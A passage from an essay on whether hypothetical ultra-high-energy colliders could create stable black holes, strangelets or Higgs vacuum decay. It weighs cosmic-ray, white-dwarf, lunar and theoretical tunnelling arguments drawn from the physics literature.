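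This takes so little energy because every particle contributes to the same event. That event is a collision of two trillion particles at once, so counts of natural two-particle collisions don't apply to it.

The sketch shows that neither energy nor power has to be the obstacle, but its other requirements are hard to meet. The beams have to meet with an accuracy of about 10^-29 metres, a hundred-billionth of the smallest movement that LIGO has measured. The accelerating field has to stay just below the Schwinger field for 10 km. The particles also have to be bosons, which can share the same state, but Brooks's example is photons, which an electric field cannot accelerate. With particles that can't share a state, such as electrons, the machine grows to 1,000 km and its power to 266 billion watts.

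Brooks considers preserving the beam's quality even harder than aligning it. The last magnet before the collision has to bend the particles inwards, which makes them radiate and blurs the focus. This effect sets the Oide limit, a minimum spot size that hardly depends on the beam's energy. Brooks's suggestions for avoiding it include accelerating the particles again after the last magnet, using specially prepared light to remove disorder from the beam, and focusing with the gravity of dense matter.

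If builders could get past the Oide limit, quantum uncertainty would still set a smallest spot. Zimmermann, Aßmann and colleagues, in *Review of Accelerator Limitations and Routes to Ultimate Beams*, derive the highest luminosity it allows for electrons:

L ≈ γ P δ / (π λ ħc),

where P is the power of a beam, δ the relative spread of its momentum and λ about 3.9×10^-13 metres. For collisions at 1 TeV, with a million watts and a spread of 1%, this gives 2.7×10^43 per square centimetre per second. That is about 500 million times the record of 5.1×10^34, which the Japanese collider SuperKEKB set in 2024. (Zimmermann and colleagues print 2.7×10^51 and put the gap at more than 17 orders of magnitude, but they seem to have converted square metres to square centimetres the wrong way round.)

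Multiplying this luminosity by σ_hard shows that the fraction of crossings that produce a hard collision equals δ at every energy, because the spot shrinks exactly as fast as the target does. Each hard event therefore requires an energy of √s/δ, which grows in proportion to the collision energy instead of its cube. For a spread of 1%, this is 100 times the collision energy. At that spread, a Planck event would require 2×10^11 joules, which CERN uses in about a quarter of an hour.

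No known technique comes close to producing the spot required, which would be 2×10^-26 metres wide at 10^11 GeV and about 10^-34 metres wide at the Planck energy. Zimmermann and colleagues leave out the Oide limit and the radiation that each beam causes in the other. Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can yet handle beams that small, even at a few TeV.

Even if builders fell short of the quantum limit and focused electrons only to 10^-18 metres, about the smallest movement LIGO can detect, each hard collision at 10^11 GeV would take about a millionth as much energy. The Sun's output could then power around 10^8 hard collisions a second, and the machine would overtake a natural record enhanced 10^9 times in about a day instead of 5,000 years. At the quantum limit, it would overtake one enhanced 10^20 times in about four seconds. A large source enhancement factor is therefore reassuring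 only about machines with beams wider than about 10^-14 metres.

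## Slow products, heavy nuclei and beams that nature does not make

One collision can be more dangerous than another with the same √s if its products leave more slowly, because a black hole or strangelet has to stop inside a planet or star before it can grow.

### Products that fly straight through the Earth

Suppose that a cosmic-ray proton hits a proton of mass m at rest, and that all the available energy goes into one new object of mass M. The cosmic ray needs an energy of M²/2m, and the new object carries that energy away. Its γ, or energy divided by rest energy, is therefore

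γ = M / 2m.

For an object of 14 TeV, the heaviest the LHC could make, γ is about 7,500. Giddings and Mangano find that γ can reach about 45,000, because the quark or gluon at rest carries only part of its proton's energy. At either value, the object crosses the Earth in 0.04 seconds. The Earth's gravity can hold only objects slower than 11 km/s, or 1/27,000 of the speed of light.

In a collider the momenta of the two protons cancel, but the quarks or gluons that collide rarely carry equal shares of their protons' momentum. Most black holes produced at the LHC would therefore also move fast enough to escape the Earth. A small fraction would not, and even one trapped black hole would be a concern.

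An electrically charged black hole poses little problem for the safety argument, because charged particles steadily lose energy as they pass through matter. Giddings and Mangano estimate that the Earth would stop singly charged holes of up to about 7 TeV, and that the Sun would stop holes well above 100 TeV. Both have survived billions of years of cosmic rays. But a neutral hole interacts only through gravity, and would hit roughly one particle on its way through the Earth.

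Whether a body can stop such a hole depends on its column density, the mass per square centimetre along the hole's path. If there are two extra dimensions, stopping a neutral 14 TeV hole takes up to 6.5×10^15 grams per square centimetre. The neutron-star figure below comes from Sokolov and Pshirkov, and the white-dwarf figures from Giddings and Mangano.

| Body | Column density through the centre (g/cm²) | Share of what is needed |
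|---|---|---|
| Earth | 7×10^9 | a millionth |
| Sun | about 4×10^12 | 1/1,600 |
| White dwarf, 1 solar mass | 1.3×10^16 | 2 times |
| White dwarf, 1.2 solar masses | 3.8×10^16 | 6 times |
| Neutron star | 10^20 | 15,000 times |

The survival of the Earth and the Sun is therefore no evidence against stable neutral holes.

### The evidence from dense stars

A white dwarf is the burnt-out core of a star, with about the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth. Giddings and Mangano used white dwarfs to repair the cosmic-ray safety argument. They assumed that a black hole would grow at the fastest plausible rate inside the Earth and at the slowest plausible rate inside a white dwarf.

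They first asked which black holes could threaten the Earth. With four or more extra dimensions, gravity returns to its ordinary weakness at such short distances that a hole would need around 100 billion years to consume the planet. With three, it would need at least 6 billion years, longer than the Sun will last. The time could be short, perhaps tens of thousands of years, only with one or two extra dimensions. More generally, a hole is a threat only if the stronger gravity extends to about 200 ångströms, roughly the width of a hundred atoms.

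If the LHC could make these dangerous holes, cosmic rays would also have made them on white dwarfs. Even if every cosmic ray were an iron nucleus, a suitable white dwarf would have captured more than 5,000 holes in ten million years. A hole would consume a white dwarf about 19,000 times faster than it would consume the Earth. Giddings and Mangano list eight white dwarfs of about the right mass, with ages from 100 million to 2.5 billion years. Their survival rules out the dangerous holes.

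The stars must also have weak magnetic fields, because a strong field makes cosmic rays radiate away their energy before they reach the surface. A white dwarf's field must be below a few hundred thousand gauss. Neutron stars have fields of at least 10^8 gauss, which limit protons to about 1.8×10^17 eV, barely enough to match the LHC's collision energy.

Giddings and Mangano found a way around this for neutron stars that orbit another star. A cosmic ray can hit the companion and make a neutral hole there, which flies into the neutron star unaffected by its field. But if a tenth of the cosmic rays are protons, a typical pair would have delivered only about ten holes of 14 TeV, and a heavier mixture would have delivered fewer.

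The calculation also assumes that radiation from infalling matter does not hold back a black hole's growth, and that astronomers' estimates of the white dwarfs' masses and ages are roughly right. These assumptions are modest and the margins for the LHC are large, so the repaired argument is convincing for that collider.

### Where the dense stars stop helping

The margins shrink quickly at higher energies. Let M be the energy at which gravity becomes strong in a theory with two extra dimensions. Sokolov and Pshirkov take the lightest black hole to have an energy of 5M. In their formula, the column density needed to stop a newly made hole grows roughly as M^(10/3), because heavier holes are harder to stop and start with more energy.

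For a white dwarf of 1.2 solar masses, the limit for neutral holes is M = 7.3 TeV. Better knowledge of cosmic rays would hardly help, because even a pure proton flux raises it only to 7.4 TeV. Neutron stars could stop heavier holes, but too few would reach them, so their limit is only between 4.1 and 5.4 TeV. These limits do not cover the full range of the proposed 100 TeV collider, which could make black holes for values of M up to nearly 14 TeV. The survival of white dwarfs does rule out stable charged holes over this whole range, provided that at least 1.5 in 100,000 of the relevant cosmic rays are protons.

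The gap has an upper end, because a hole grows more slowly when M is larger. Sokolov and Pshirkov's growth times inside the Earth come to at least

t ≈ 50,000 years × (M / 1 TeV)².

This reaches 5 billion years, about the remaining life of the Sun, at M ≈ 300 TeV. The unprotected range for two extra dimensions therefore runs from 7.3 to about 300 TeV. A collider of 10^8 GeV could explore all of it. A collider of 10^13 GeV would make heavier holes, but they would take almost as long to grow, since nearly all the growth would still remain.

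The white-dwarf evidence cannot cover such energies. To match a 10^13 GeV collider by hitting a proton at rest, a cosmic ray would need 5×10^25 GeV, four million times the Planck energy. Even a 10^10 GeV collider would require a cosmic ray with more than four times the Planck energy to match it.

Head-on collisions in space provide little evidence that slow products are safe. They leave a slow product only if the two particles have nearly equal energies and nearly opposite directions. If "slow" means less than about a tenth of the speed of light, roughly one collision in a hundred leaves one. Of the estimated 4×10^8 hard collisions above 10^10 GeV in open space, about 3 million would have left slow products. Even if each had fallen into a star and made it explode, nobody would have noticed, because the visible universe produces that many supernovae in a few days.

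For slow neutral holes, a high-energy collider's safety therefore rests on theory, but the theory is strong. As Giddings and Mangano explain, anything ordinary particles can combine to make can also decay back into ordinary particles unless a conservation law forbids it, and no known law prevents a black hole from decaying. A hole of 10^13 GeV would last longer than one from the LHC, but if M = 10 TeV, it should still evaporate in roughly 10^-13 seconds.

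Higher energies could also create new kinds of particles. Some theories predict magnetic monopoles, particles with a single magnetic pole, that would make protons fall apart. Ellis and colleagues dismiss light monopoles at the LHC because cosmic rays would have made them too, and their strong magnetic charge would have stopped them inside the Earth. But the monopoles that theorists expect to destroy protons weigh 10^15 GeV or more, and there is no such cosmic-ray evidence that a machine making them would be safe. However, a monopole doesn't grow as it destroys protons, so the destruction would not speed up as it would with a black hole.

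### Nuclei of lead

In *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow*, Lev Okun recalls that his colleague Andrei Sakharov objected that nobody had collided two lead nuclei. The objection was reasonable because, in a direct hit between two heavy nuclei, hundreds of quarks collide and fill a larger volume with dense energy than two protons can.

Hut extended the cosmic-ray count to heavy nuclei in 1984. Jaffe and colleagues later updated it to

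N ≈ 10^47 × a² × (56/A)^2.7 × (100 GeV / E)^3.4,

where N is the number of collisions in our past light cone, A the number of nucleons in each nucleus, E the energy per nucleon and a the nucleus's abundance relative to iron. If nuclei as heavy as lead are a hundred-thousandth as common as iron, N is about 3×10^30 at the LHC's energy for lead. With the lowest abundance Okun mentions, 10^-10, it is still about 3×10^20. For vacuum decay, this answers Sakharov's objection at present energies.

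The cosmic-ray record doesn't settle the safety question about heavy nuclei for a much larger machine. A lead nucleus shares its energy among some 208 nucleons, so a head-on collision at 10^10 GeV per pair of nucleons requires nuclei of about 1,000 EeV, three times the highest energy recorded for a cosmic ray. At 10^13 GeV it requires 3,000 times that record. A lead collider would therefore exceed the natural record at a lower energy per nucleon than a proton collider would. If heavy nuclei are as abundant at the top of the spectrum as at low energies, perhaps 10^20 pairs of nuclei as heavy as lead have collided at 5×10^8 GeV per nucleon pair, nearly all in glancing collisions.

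### Strange matter and the Moon

Strangelets raise both the problem of heavy nuclei and the problem of motion. Jaffe and colleagues looked for evidence on the Moon, which has iron-rich soil and no atmosphere to shield it. Cosmic-ray nuclei have been hitting that iron for about 5 billion years.

A fast strangelet would probably break up in the lunar soil before it stopped. For a strangelet with a mass number of 20 and a charge of −1, the estimated survival probability is exp[−350(γ − 1)], where γ is the Lorentz factor. This gives 17% at a tenth of the speed of light and 0.07% at a fifth. A strangelet produced at rest at RHIC would have a γ of about 100 if the same collision happened on the Moon, and its survival probability would be around 10^-15,000.

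The lunar evidence is therefore useful only if some strangelets come out nearly at rest relative to the struck nucleus. Jaffe and colleagues think that some would, since particle production usually covers a wide range of speeds. Allowing for break-up by a factor of a million, they get these bounds:

| Collision on the Moon | Number so far | Upper bound on RHIC's total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, 10 GeV per nucleon | 10^28 | 2×10^-11 |
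| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2×10^22 | 10^-5 |
| "Gold" on iron, 10 GeV per nucleon | 10^23 | 2×10^-6 |
| "Gold" on iron, RHIC's energy | 2×10^17 | none |

"Gold" here means any nucleus with a charge above 70. The more closely the collision resembles RHIC's, the weaker the bound.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, of CERN, tried to avoid the speed problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space and leave a slow strangelet. (CERN might have gained from a delay at RHIC, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, so they had no obvious reason to be lenient.) Gas clouds would sweep up these strangelets as they collapsed into stars. They estimated that a typical star has collected the products of about 10^16 suitable gold collisions. A dangerous strangelet would convert the star to strange matter in an explosion like a supernova, so the observed rate of supernovae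 limits RHIC's total risk to 2×10^-8.

*Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) describes hypothetical ways that both the lunar and supernova bounds could fail. The lunar bounds disappear if only collisions between two nuclei as heavy as gold make strangelets, whatever their speed. The supernova bound fails if strangelets live for more than a millionth of a second but less than about a million years, since they could then start growing on Earth but would decay in space. It also fails if strangelets become harmless when they absorb hydrogen, the main gas between the stars.

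Kent also questioned whether positively charged strangelets are harmless. Electric repulsion keeps them away from nuclei on Earth, but the pressure inside the Sun could overcome it. Kent thought the danger small, because someone would have to carry contaminated material to the Sun, for example by sending old detector parts on a spacecraft. The danger would be harder to dismiss for a collider built around a star.

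Kent's more general criticism is that data alone cannot provide a bound. A bound of one in 50 million is useful only if the chance that its assumptions are wrong is about as small. Kent wanted one team to make the case for safety and another to look for flaws, as the physicist Francesco Calogero also urged at the time. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent objected to using these figures to call RHIC safe for 500 million years. A risk of up to 2×10^-8 every ten years adds up to about 1 over that period, so the bound does not rule out near-certain destruction.

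Jaffe and colleagues concede that no purely empirical limit covers every worst case. They reply that inventing ways around the bounds does not make strangelets any easier to produce. In one model, each extra nucleon that joins a clump costs a factor of 0.02 in probability, and each strange quark costs another 0.2. Starting from a pair of nucleons, the strangelet above, with 22 strange quarks, would appear once in

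1 / (0.02^18 × 0.2^22) ≈ 10^46 collisions.

RHIC was expected to produce 2×10^11 collisions. Kent is right about the bounds, but they were never the best evidence that RHIC was safe. The theoretical safety margin is so large that several parts of the model could be badly wrong without making RHIC dangerous.

The theoretical case for safety also gets stronger with energy. Strangelets are cold and fragile, so they are less likely to form in hotter collisions, and fewer of the original nucleons stay in the hot central region. Ellis and colleagues confirmed this pattern with particle measurements from RHIC and concluded that the LHC would be even less likely to make strangelets. The lunar evidence, by contrast, ends near 100 TeV per nucleon pair, the most that an iron nucleus of record energy could reach. At 10^13 GeV only the theory remains, and relying on it means extrapolating the measured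 trend to about two billion times the LHC's energy for lead.

### Beams of the builder's choice

A builder can fill a beam with identical particles and align their spins. As long as the particles collide in pairs, neither choice makes the collisions very different from natural ones. A proton's spin can point along its motion or against it, so two protons have four possible combinations. If cosmic rays have no preferred spin direction, a quarter of their collisions match any one combination. Polarized beams therefore reduce the number of comparable natural collisions only fourfold. Using identical particles would matter more if many of them acted together at one point.

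Cosmic rays provide even less evidence about the safety of antimatter beams. Nobody has measured what share of the highest-energy cosmic rays are antiprotons. If the share were one in 10,000, the roughly 1,000 hard proton collisions above 10^11 GeV would correspond to an expected number of only 0.2 collisions between a proton and an antiproton. Protons contain some antiquarks, so quarks and antiquarks have collided in nature, but usually with a small part of the protons' energy.

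The natural record is even weaker for electrons and muons. Nobody has detected cosmic-ray electrons anywhere near 10^9 GeV, and electrons lose energy in magnetic fields much faster than protons do. A proton of record energy that hits an electron at rest reaches a collision energy of only 18 TeV. Even at 5×10^9 GeV, a muon would travel only about 200 AU before decaying. Two muons of that energy could therefore collide in nature only close to their source, whereas a collider could produce such collisions routinely. Jaffe and colleagues note that nuclei contain a small admixture of electrons and photons, so proton collisions include a few of these encounters, but among a thousand hard collisions, probably none was between two electrons or muons at full energy.

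Neutrinos cross space freely. KM3NeT reported the most energetic one so far in 2025, at 220 PeV (2.2×10^8 GeV). It would produce a 20 TeV collision with a proton at rest, somewhat above the LHC's energy. Neutrinos could also strengthen the black-hole argument, because they can reach the surface of neutron stars whose magnetic fields keep cosmic rays out. Many of them would decay on the way only in fields of about 10^12 gauss or more, and some neutron stars have fields 10,000 times weaker. Sokolov and Pshirkov expected useful limits once telescopes detected a neutrino flux above 100 PeV. A single neutrino doesn't establish a flux, and this one has too little energy to close the gap they describe. On their assumptions, making the lightest black hole for M = 7.3 TeV takes a neutrino of nearly 3,000 PeV.

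A neutrino collider would be harder to check against nature. Sokolov and Pshirkov cite an upper limit on the neutrino flux that extends to 25 EeV. With that limit, the light-cone formula gives at most about 10^11 hard neutrino collisions above 10^10 GeV, even if neutrinos interact at full strength. A safety argument needs a minimum number of such collisions, and the true number could be zero.

At 10^13 GeV the choice of beam hardly affects the comparison, because even a collision between two protons at 10^21 eV each, the maximum for known sources, would reach only 2×10^12 GeV.

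## Whether a more energetic two-particle collision can start vacuum decay

At about 3×10^12 GeV, a collider would exceed the highest collision energy that protons from known kinds of natural sources could reach. If the best current measurements of particle masses are right, this is also roughly the energy needed to start vacuum decay. Two 100 AU arms of ordinary metal cavities could give a single pair of protons this energy, which is 500 joules. A builder would therefore need to know whether a two-particle collision with enough energy would start the decay. Physicists have studied this in several ways since the 1990s and have repeatedly found that it would not, for fields that interact only weakly with themselves.

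### The critical bubble in the Higgs field

The field most likely to be unstable is the Higgs field, which gives many other particles their mass. Its value at a given place determines how much energy empty space contains there, and the curve that relates the two is called the potential. For values far above today's, Strumia approximates the potential as

V(h) ≈ λ(h) h⁴/4, with λ(h) ≈ −b ln(h² / (e^(1/2) h_top²)) and b ≈ 0.00095.

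Here h is the value of the field, and λ measures how strongly Higgs particles act on one another. The potential rises until h reaches h_top, the instability scale, and then turns downward. It falls below zero at about 1.3 times h_top, and beyond that the field in a region of space can release energy by moving to still higher values. Based on the best current measurements, h_top is around 10^10 GeV.

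For a region to grow, the field inside must exceed h_top, and the region must be wide enough to pay for its wall. Strumia solved the field's equation of motion numerically and found that the critical bubble with the lowest energy has

E ≈ 9.7 h_top / √b ≈ 3×10^12 GeV.

The field at its centre is about four times h_top. Its radius is about 2.6×10^-25 metres, less than a billionth of a proton's.

Such a bubble is a smooth field that, like a radio wave, consists of many quanta (the particles of the field) acting in step. Strumia finds that any bubble able to grow contains at least about 1/b, or 1,000, Higgs bosons, however energetic they are. The lowest-energy one contains about 2,300, averaging a little over 10^9 GeV each.

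Two protons with 1.5×10^12 GeV each have enough energy to form this bubble, but that energy is in two fast particles. It would have to end up in a thousand or more much slower particles, all in phase and in the same tiny region.

### From two particles to a thousand

A simple calculation shows how unlikely this is. If the quanta did not interact, the chance of finding empty space in the state of a classical wave averaging N quanta would be e^-N. Starting with two quanta of the right kind instead of none multiplies that chance by N²/2. For N = 1,000, the chance rises only from e^-1000 to about e^-987, or roughly 10^-429.

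Real quanta do interact, and strong enough interactions can remove the obstacle. Pavešić, Di Liberto and Montangero (2025), in *Scattering and induced false vacuum decay in the two-dimensional quantum Ising model*, simulated a 24-by-24 grid of quantum magnets, or spins, prepared in a metastable state, and sent two ripples towards each other across it. When the energy difference between the metastable and stable states was small, the ripples scattered as usual. When the difference exceeded a sharp threshold, their collision created a bubble of the stable state, which expanded until it filled the grid.

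The threshold was far from the value at which the ripples would have had enough energy to make a critical bubble. Pavešić and colleagues conclude that the strength of the interaction matters as well as the energy. Their interactions were also strong and their bubbles small. By their energy formula, a critical bubble in the case they show covers about 35 spins, compared with at least 1,000 quanta for the Higgs field.

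*Collision Dynamics of False-Vacuum Oscillons* (2026) describes another way a collision can start vacuum decay. In models with one dimension of space, two colliding oscillons, which are long-lived lumps of field, easily started a decay that neither could have started alone. But an oscillon already contains many quanta, so this result provides little evidence about collisions between two single particles.

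### How far energy lowers the barrier

Vacuum decay can also happen spontaneously, by quantum tunnelling, with a probability proportional to e^(−S₀). The calculations ask how far a collision can reduce the exponent S₀. The physicist Mikhail Voloshin worked this out for bubbles with thin walls, an approximation that holds when the two vacua have nearly the same energy. In terms of σ and ε, the wall energy and energy release from the earlier bubble formula, the two relevant quantities are

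S₀ = 27π²σ⁴ / (2ε³) and E_crit = 16πσ³ / (3ε²).

In Voloshin's calculation, the particles must first form a small bubble, which must then tunnel to the critical size. More energy makes the tunnelling easier, and at E_crit no tunnelling is needed. But two particles are less likely to form a bubble the more energetic it is. The total exponent therefore falls to a minimum of about 0.16 S₀ at E_crit and rises at higher energies. Strumia repeated the calculation numerically and got the same result.

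The exponent rises at energies above E_crit because of an artificial assumption that all the collision energy must go into the bubble. Its minimum is more important. An exponent of 1,000 would fall to 160, making decay enormously more likely, but the probability would still be only about 10^-69.

Bubbles in the Higgs potential have thick walls because the potential lacks two vacua of nearly equal energy. In *False Vacuum Decay Induced by Particle Collisions*, Kuznetsov and Tinyakov (1997) studied a potential closer to the Higgs case, in the usual three dimensions of space. Their method cannot handle two particles directly, so they calculated the exponent that suppresses decay in collisions of many particles and extrapolated to few. They assumed, as earlier work had suggested, that this limit gives the answer for two. At the energy of the critical bubble, about 80% of the original exponent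 remained, and decay stayed exponentially unlikely up to at least ten times that energy. Since the exponent grows as the number of particles falls, their many-particle values are lower limits on the exponent for two.

That left open whether the exponent might fall to zero at much higher energies. *Instanton-like transitions at high energies in (1+1) dimensional scalar models* (1994) had already found that it never reaches zero in one dimension of space, but did not establish whether it stays large. In *High-energy limit of collision-induced false vacuum decay* (2015), Demidov and Levkov found that in another one-dimensional model the exponent falls as the energy rises, reaches a minimum somewhat above the energy of the critical bubble, and then stays constant at all higher energies.

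Their solutions also show why. The two particles shed many slow quanta, which form the bubble, and the particles carry away the remaining energy. Once a collision has enough energy to form the bubble in the most favourable way, any extra energy leaves with the particles.

Demidov and Levkov also had to extrapolate from many particles to two. They expect the resulting exponent to be accurate to within 5%, but they are less sure of the energy at which it stops falling. They cannot completely rule out that for two particles it keeps falling towards its minimum however high the energy goes, though that minimum would not be zero.

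A more general argument supports this. A particle's behaviour at low energy depends partly on everything it could turn into at high energy. If collisions above the barrier made bubbles freely, they would noticeably change the low-energy behaviour of weakly interacting particles, and ordinary calculations of that behaviour would fail. *Electroweak Baryon Number Non-Conservation in the Early Universe*, a 1996 review, notes that the results for vacuum decay agree with this argument.

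Colliders don't use beams of Higgs bosons, so collisions between other particles matter too. Monin and Voloshin (2010), in *Semiclassical calculation of an induced decay of false vacuum*, considered particles of a second field that interacts only weakly with the unstable one. In their one-dimensional model, the probability that a collision starts decay contains the same exponential factor as spontaneous decay, multiplied by a factor that depends on the particles' mass. The model's cross-section falls as the energy rises.

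### The real Higgs potential

Strumia gives two arguments that a collision helps even less for the Higgs field. In the first, a simple formula gives a thick-walled bubble a fixed shape, and only the height of the field varies. Energy then makes tunnelling easier by exactly as much as it makes the first step harder, so the exponent doesn't change. Strumia admits that the simplified shape can't capture the full problem, but the result is close to the 80% that Kuznetsov and Tinyakov found.

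The second argument is based on the shape of the potential. The exponent for spontaneous decay is about 8π²/(3|λ|), and |λ| grows with the field until close to the Planck energy. Spontaneous decay therefore happens mostly through very strong fields, where the exponent is lowest. A collision near the instability scale can assist decay only through weaker fields, where the exponent starts much higher. The formula gives roughly 12,000 at the field strength of the critical bubble, and even 16% of that is about 1,900.

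If a fraction ξ of the exponent remains in a collision, the collision offers a better route than spontaneous decay only above an energy of about

E ≈ M (h_top / M)^√(1 − ξ),

where M is 2.4×10^18 GeV, a version of the Planck energy. For an instability scale of 10^10 GeV this gives:

| Share of the exponent that remains | Energy needed |
|---|---|
| 16% (thin walls) | 5×10^10 GeV |
| 80% (Kuznetsov and Tinyakov) | 4×10^14 GeV |
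| 100% (Strumia's simplified bubble) | 2×10^18 GeV |

The middle row is the most realistic because it comes from a full numerical calculation with thick walls. At 4×10^14 GeV, a proton collider powered by a star would make about one hard collision every 40 years.

### Higgsplosion

One line of work seemed to contradict all this. In the standard method of calculation, which adds up ever more complicated ways for particles to interact, the cross-section for producing N Higgs bosons behaves as

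σ_N ∝ N! (λ/4π)^N.

The factor N! reflects the rapidly growing number of ways for one particle to branch into N. Each additional boson multiplies the cross-section by about Nλ/4π, which is less than 1 when N is small but more than 1 once N exceeds 4π/λ. A critical bubble contains roughly that many bosons. If the formula held, the cross-section would eventually become large, a possibility theorists named Higgsplosion, and a collision might then produce a bubble quite easily.

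The formula is less alarming than this suggests. N! is roughly (N/e)^N, so at N = 4π/λ the cross-section still contains a factor of about e^-N. The product N!(λ/4π)^N exceeds 1 only at about 2.7 times that number of bosons, and by then the method has stopped working because successive corrections no longer get smaller.

Strumia illustrates the failure with a toy problem that replaces the field with a single number. The standard method gives the same N! growth and breaks down at the same point, but the exact answer, an ordinary integral, stays exponentially small. The method fails because so many quanta in one place make a strong classical field, which a calculation that starts from empty space cannot describe.

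The toy problem doesn't settle what happens when N is close to 4π/λ, the range that matters for vacuum decay. For that range, Strumia relies on a later calculation in four spacetime dimensions, which also gave an exponentially small cross-section. Higgsplosion therefore looks like an artifact of the approximation.

### Comparing the collisions with the exponent

Strumia puts the exponent for the Higgs field at about 1,000. A star-powered proton collider running at 10^10 GeV for ten billion years would make about 2×10^22 hard collisions, or e^51. The table compares this count with others, first for the full exponent and then for the lower value of 160 that thin walls would allow. The machines in the last three rows run for ten billion years at 10^10 GeV.

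| Collisions | Number | Expected decays at e^-1000 each | Expected decays at e^-160 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmic rays in open space, hard, above 10^11 GeV | e^7 | e^-993 | e^-153 |
| Cosmic rays near their sources, Strumia's upper limit | e^160 | e^-840 | about 1 |
| Star-powered proton collider, hard | e^51 | e^-949 | e^-109 |
| The same collider, glancing collisions included | e^103 | e^-897 | e^-57 |
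| Star-powered electron beams at the quantum limit of focusing | e^96 | e^-904 | e^-64 |

A star could not power enough two-particle collisions to make a difference to the chance of vacuum decay in the Higgs field. At 3×10^12 GeV, where a collision has the full energy of the critical bubble, the proton collider would produce only about e^34 hard collisions.

The natural record can't confirm that the chance of vacuum decay per collision is as small as e^-1000. Even e^160 harmless collisions, almost certainly far more than the record contains, would show only that the chance is below about e^-160. The case for safety at energies above the natural record therefore depends on the theory.

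The vacuum could have decayed spontaneously in any of roughly e^460 regions of our past light cone, each as wide as a critical bubble and lasting as long as light takes to cross it. If a collision leaves the exponent unchanged, as in Strumia's first argument, even e^160 collisions add almost nothing to the risk of spontaneous decay.

Part of the theory can be tested, because the same mathematics describes a rare process in which the weak nuclear force changes the number of protons and neutrons. The barrier to this process is only about 10 TeV high. Demidov and Levkov estimate that two-particle collisions cross it with a probability of around 10^-100, if the suppression exponent reaches its minimum near 15 TeV. A 100 TeV collider should therefore never produce the process. If it did, the same reasoning would no longer be a good basis for calling a larger machine safe.

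### Black holes as seeds

Gravity might provide a way around the exponential suppression. Strumia notes that two particles colliding above the Planck energy should form a black hole without this suppression, because a black hole has an enormous number of possible internal states. The black hole could then help a bubble form.

A small black hole made in a collision sits in cold, empty space, and its radiation thins out as it travels outward. Recent papers that account for this find much less danger of vacuum decay than several papers since 2014 that treated the hole's heat as if it filled the surrounding space. Those papers concluded that the heat could push the Higgs field over its barrier. By one estimate, holes of up to a billion Planck masses might set off the decay before they evaporated.

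Rossi (2025), in *Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse*, calculated the exponent for a thin-walled bubble around a hole that forms from collapsing matter. The hole lowers the exponent most, to 87% of its value in empty space, when the hole's radius is about a quarter of the bubble's. Much larger holes make decay less likely, and much smaller ones make no difference.

The black hole that would most help form a bubble the size of Strumia's would weigh about 40 kilograms. Making it by colliding two particles would take about two billion times the Planck energy. Even the 28-gram black hole in Brooks's design, which takes trillions of particles at once to make, would be more than a thousand times too light.

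*Dissipative Losses In Black Hole-Induced Vacuum Decay* (Geller and Telem, 2026) explains why the smallest and hottest black holes are so ineffective at starting vacuum decay. Such a hole can throw off a very fast bubble wall, apparently with enough energy to cross the barrier, but simulations in the paper show that the wall quickly radiates most of that energy. For slightly larger holes, the exponent can fall by more than Rossi found. If the wall's thickness is 1% of the critical radius, the paper's best-case formula leaves about half of the exponent. But the decay is always exponentially unlikely, and for very small holes the rate returns to that of empty space.

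Hu, Kamada and Shkerin (2026), in *False vacuum decay catalyzed by black hole in a heat bath*, also found that the exponent can drop by about half in a simplified model with one dimension of space. If the surroundings stay cold, the exponent never reaches zero, however hot the black hole becomes. In three dimensions, the radiation would spread out and promote decay even less. But the model leaves out the change in the black hole's own entropy, on which the earlier alarming results partly depend.

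A black hole is more dangerous when its surroundings are as hot as it is. Gorbunov, Levkov and Maslov (2026), in *Thermal false vacuum decay near black holes is aspherical*, studied this case with a potential similar to that of the Higgs field. They found that the hole made decay more likely than the same heat would alone, but decay was still exponentially unlikely. Such conditions could have existed around small black holes in the early universe, but a collider doesn't produce them.

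Nobody has yet done the full calculation for a newly made black hole and a thick-walled Higgs bubble. But even if an exponent of 1,000 were halved, the probability of decay would still be only e^-500 for each hole. A star-powered proton collider would also make practically no holes, because hard collisions at the Planck energy would use far too much energy.

### The top quark and unknown fields

The instability scale depends strongly on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. Within the current uncertainties, the scale could be far above 10^10 GeV, or the Higgs potential might never turn downward. Strumia suggests measuring the top quark's mass more precisely with an electron–positron or muon collider running at the lowest energy that produces pairs of top quarks.

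The result would change the relevant machine size more than it would change the exponent. The energy of a critical bubble is proportional to the instability scale, so raising the scale from 10^10 to 10^12 GeV would raise the energy from 500 to 50,000 joules. The number of Higgs bosons depends on b and would stay near 1,000.

These calculations also assume that no undiscovered particles change the Higgs potential between the energies of today's colliders and 10^10 GeV. New particles could remove the instability or make it worse. Strumia mentions that new physics could let a collision turn into a classical field without the exponential suppression, as happens with black holes, but nothing in the known theory does this.

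A second unstable field would be a more serious problem. A critical bubble contains roughly 4π/λ quanta, where λ is the field's self-coupling. At λ = 1 that is only about a dozen, which two colliding particles might well produce. The grid of spins shows that two particles can create a critical bubble when interactions are strong.

But such a vacuum should have decayed spontaneously long ago. Our past light cone contains about e^460 opportunities for decay, so our vacuum's survival suggests that the exponent for spontaneous decay is at least about 460 for any field with an instability scale near 10^10 GeV. (This treats our survival as ordinary evidence.) If a collision can lower the exponent to no less than 16% of that value, it would still be at least 74. The star-powered proton collider, with its e^51 hard collisions, would then have a total risk of at most about e^-23, or one in ten billion.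 Electron beams focused to the quantum limit would produce e^96 hard collisions, enough to expect decay if the exponent were 74. If 80% of the exponent remains, as Kuznetsov and Tinyakov found for thick walls, it would be about 370, and neither machine would come close to triggering decay.

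## Bringing many particles together at one point

Two colliding particles almost never start vacuum decay in the Higgs field, because they would first have to turn into a thousand or more Higgs bosons moving in step. A machine that brings a thousand particles together doesn't need that conversion. If it arranges them well enough, the field can cross its barrier by ordinary classical motion, and the factor of about e^-1000 that suppresses decay in two-particle collisions no longer applies.

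### How many cosmic rays have met at once

Several particles collide together only if they come within about a wavelength of one another at the same moment. At 10^10 GeV the wavelength, ħc/E, is 2×10^-26 metres. When some cosmic rays meet, the chance that one more joins them is roughly the number of cosmic rays in a box of that width. If C_k is the number of meetings of k cosmic rays in our past light cone, Strumia's estimate amounts to

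C_k / C_(k−1) ≈ n_s (ħc/E)³ ≈ (E₀/E)^5,

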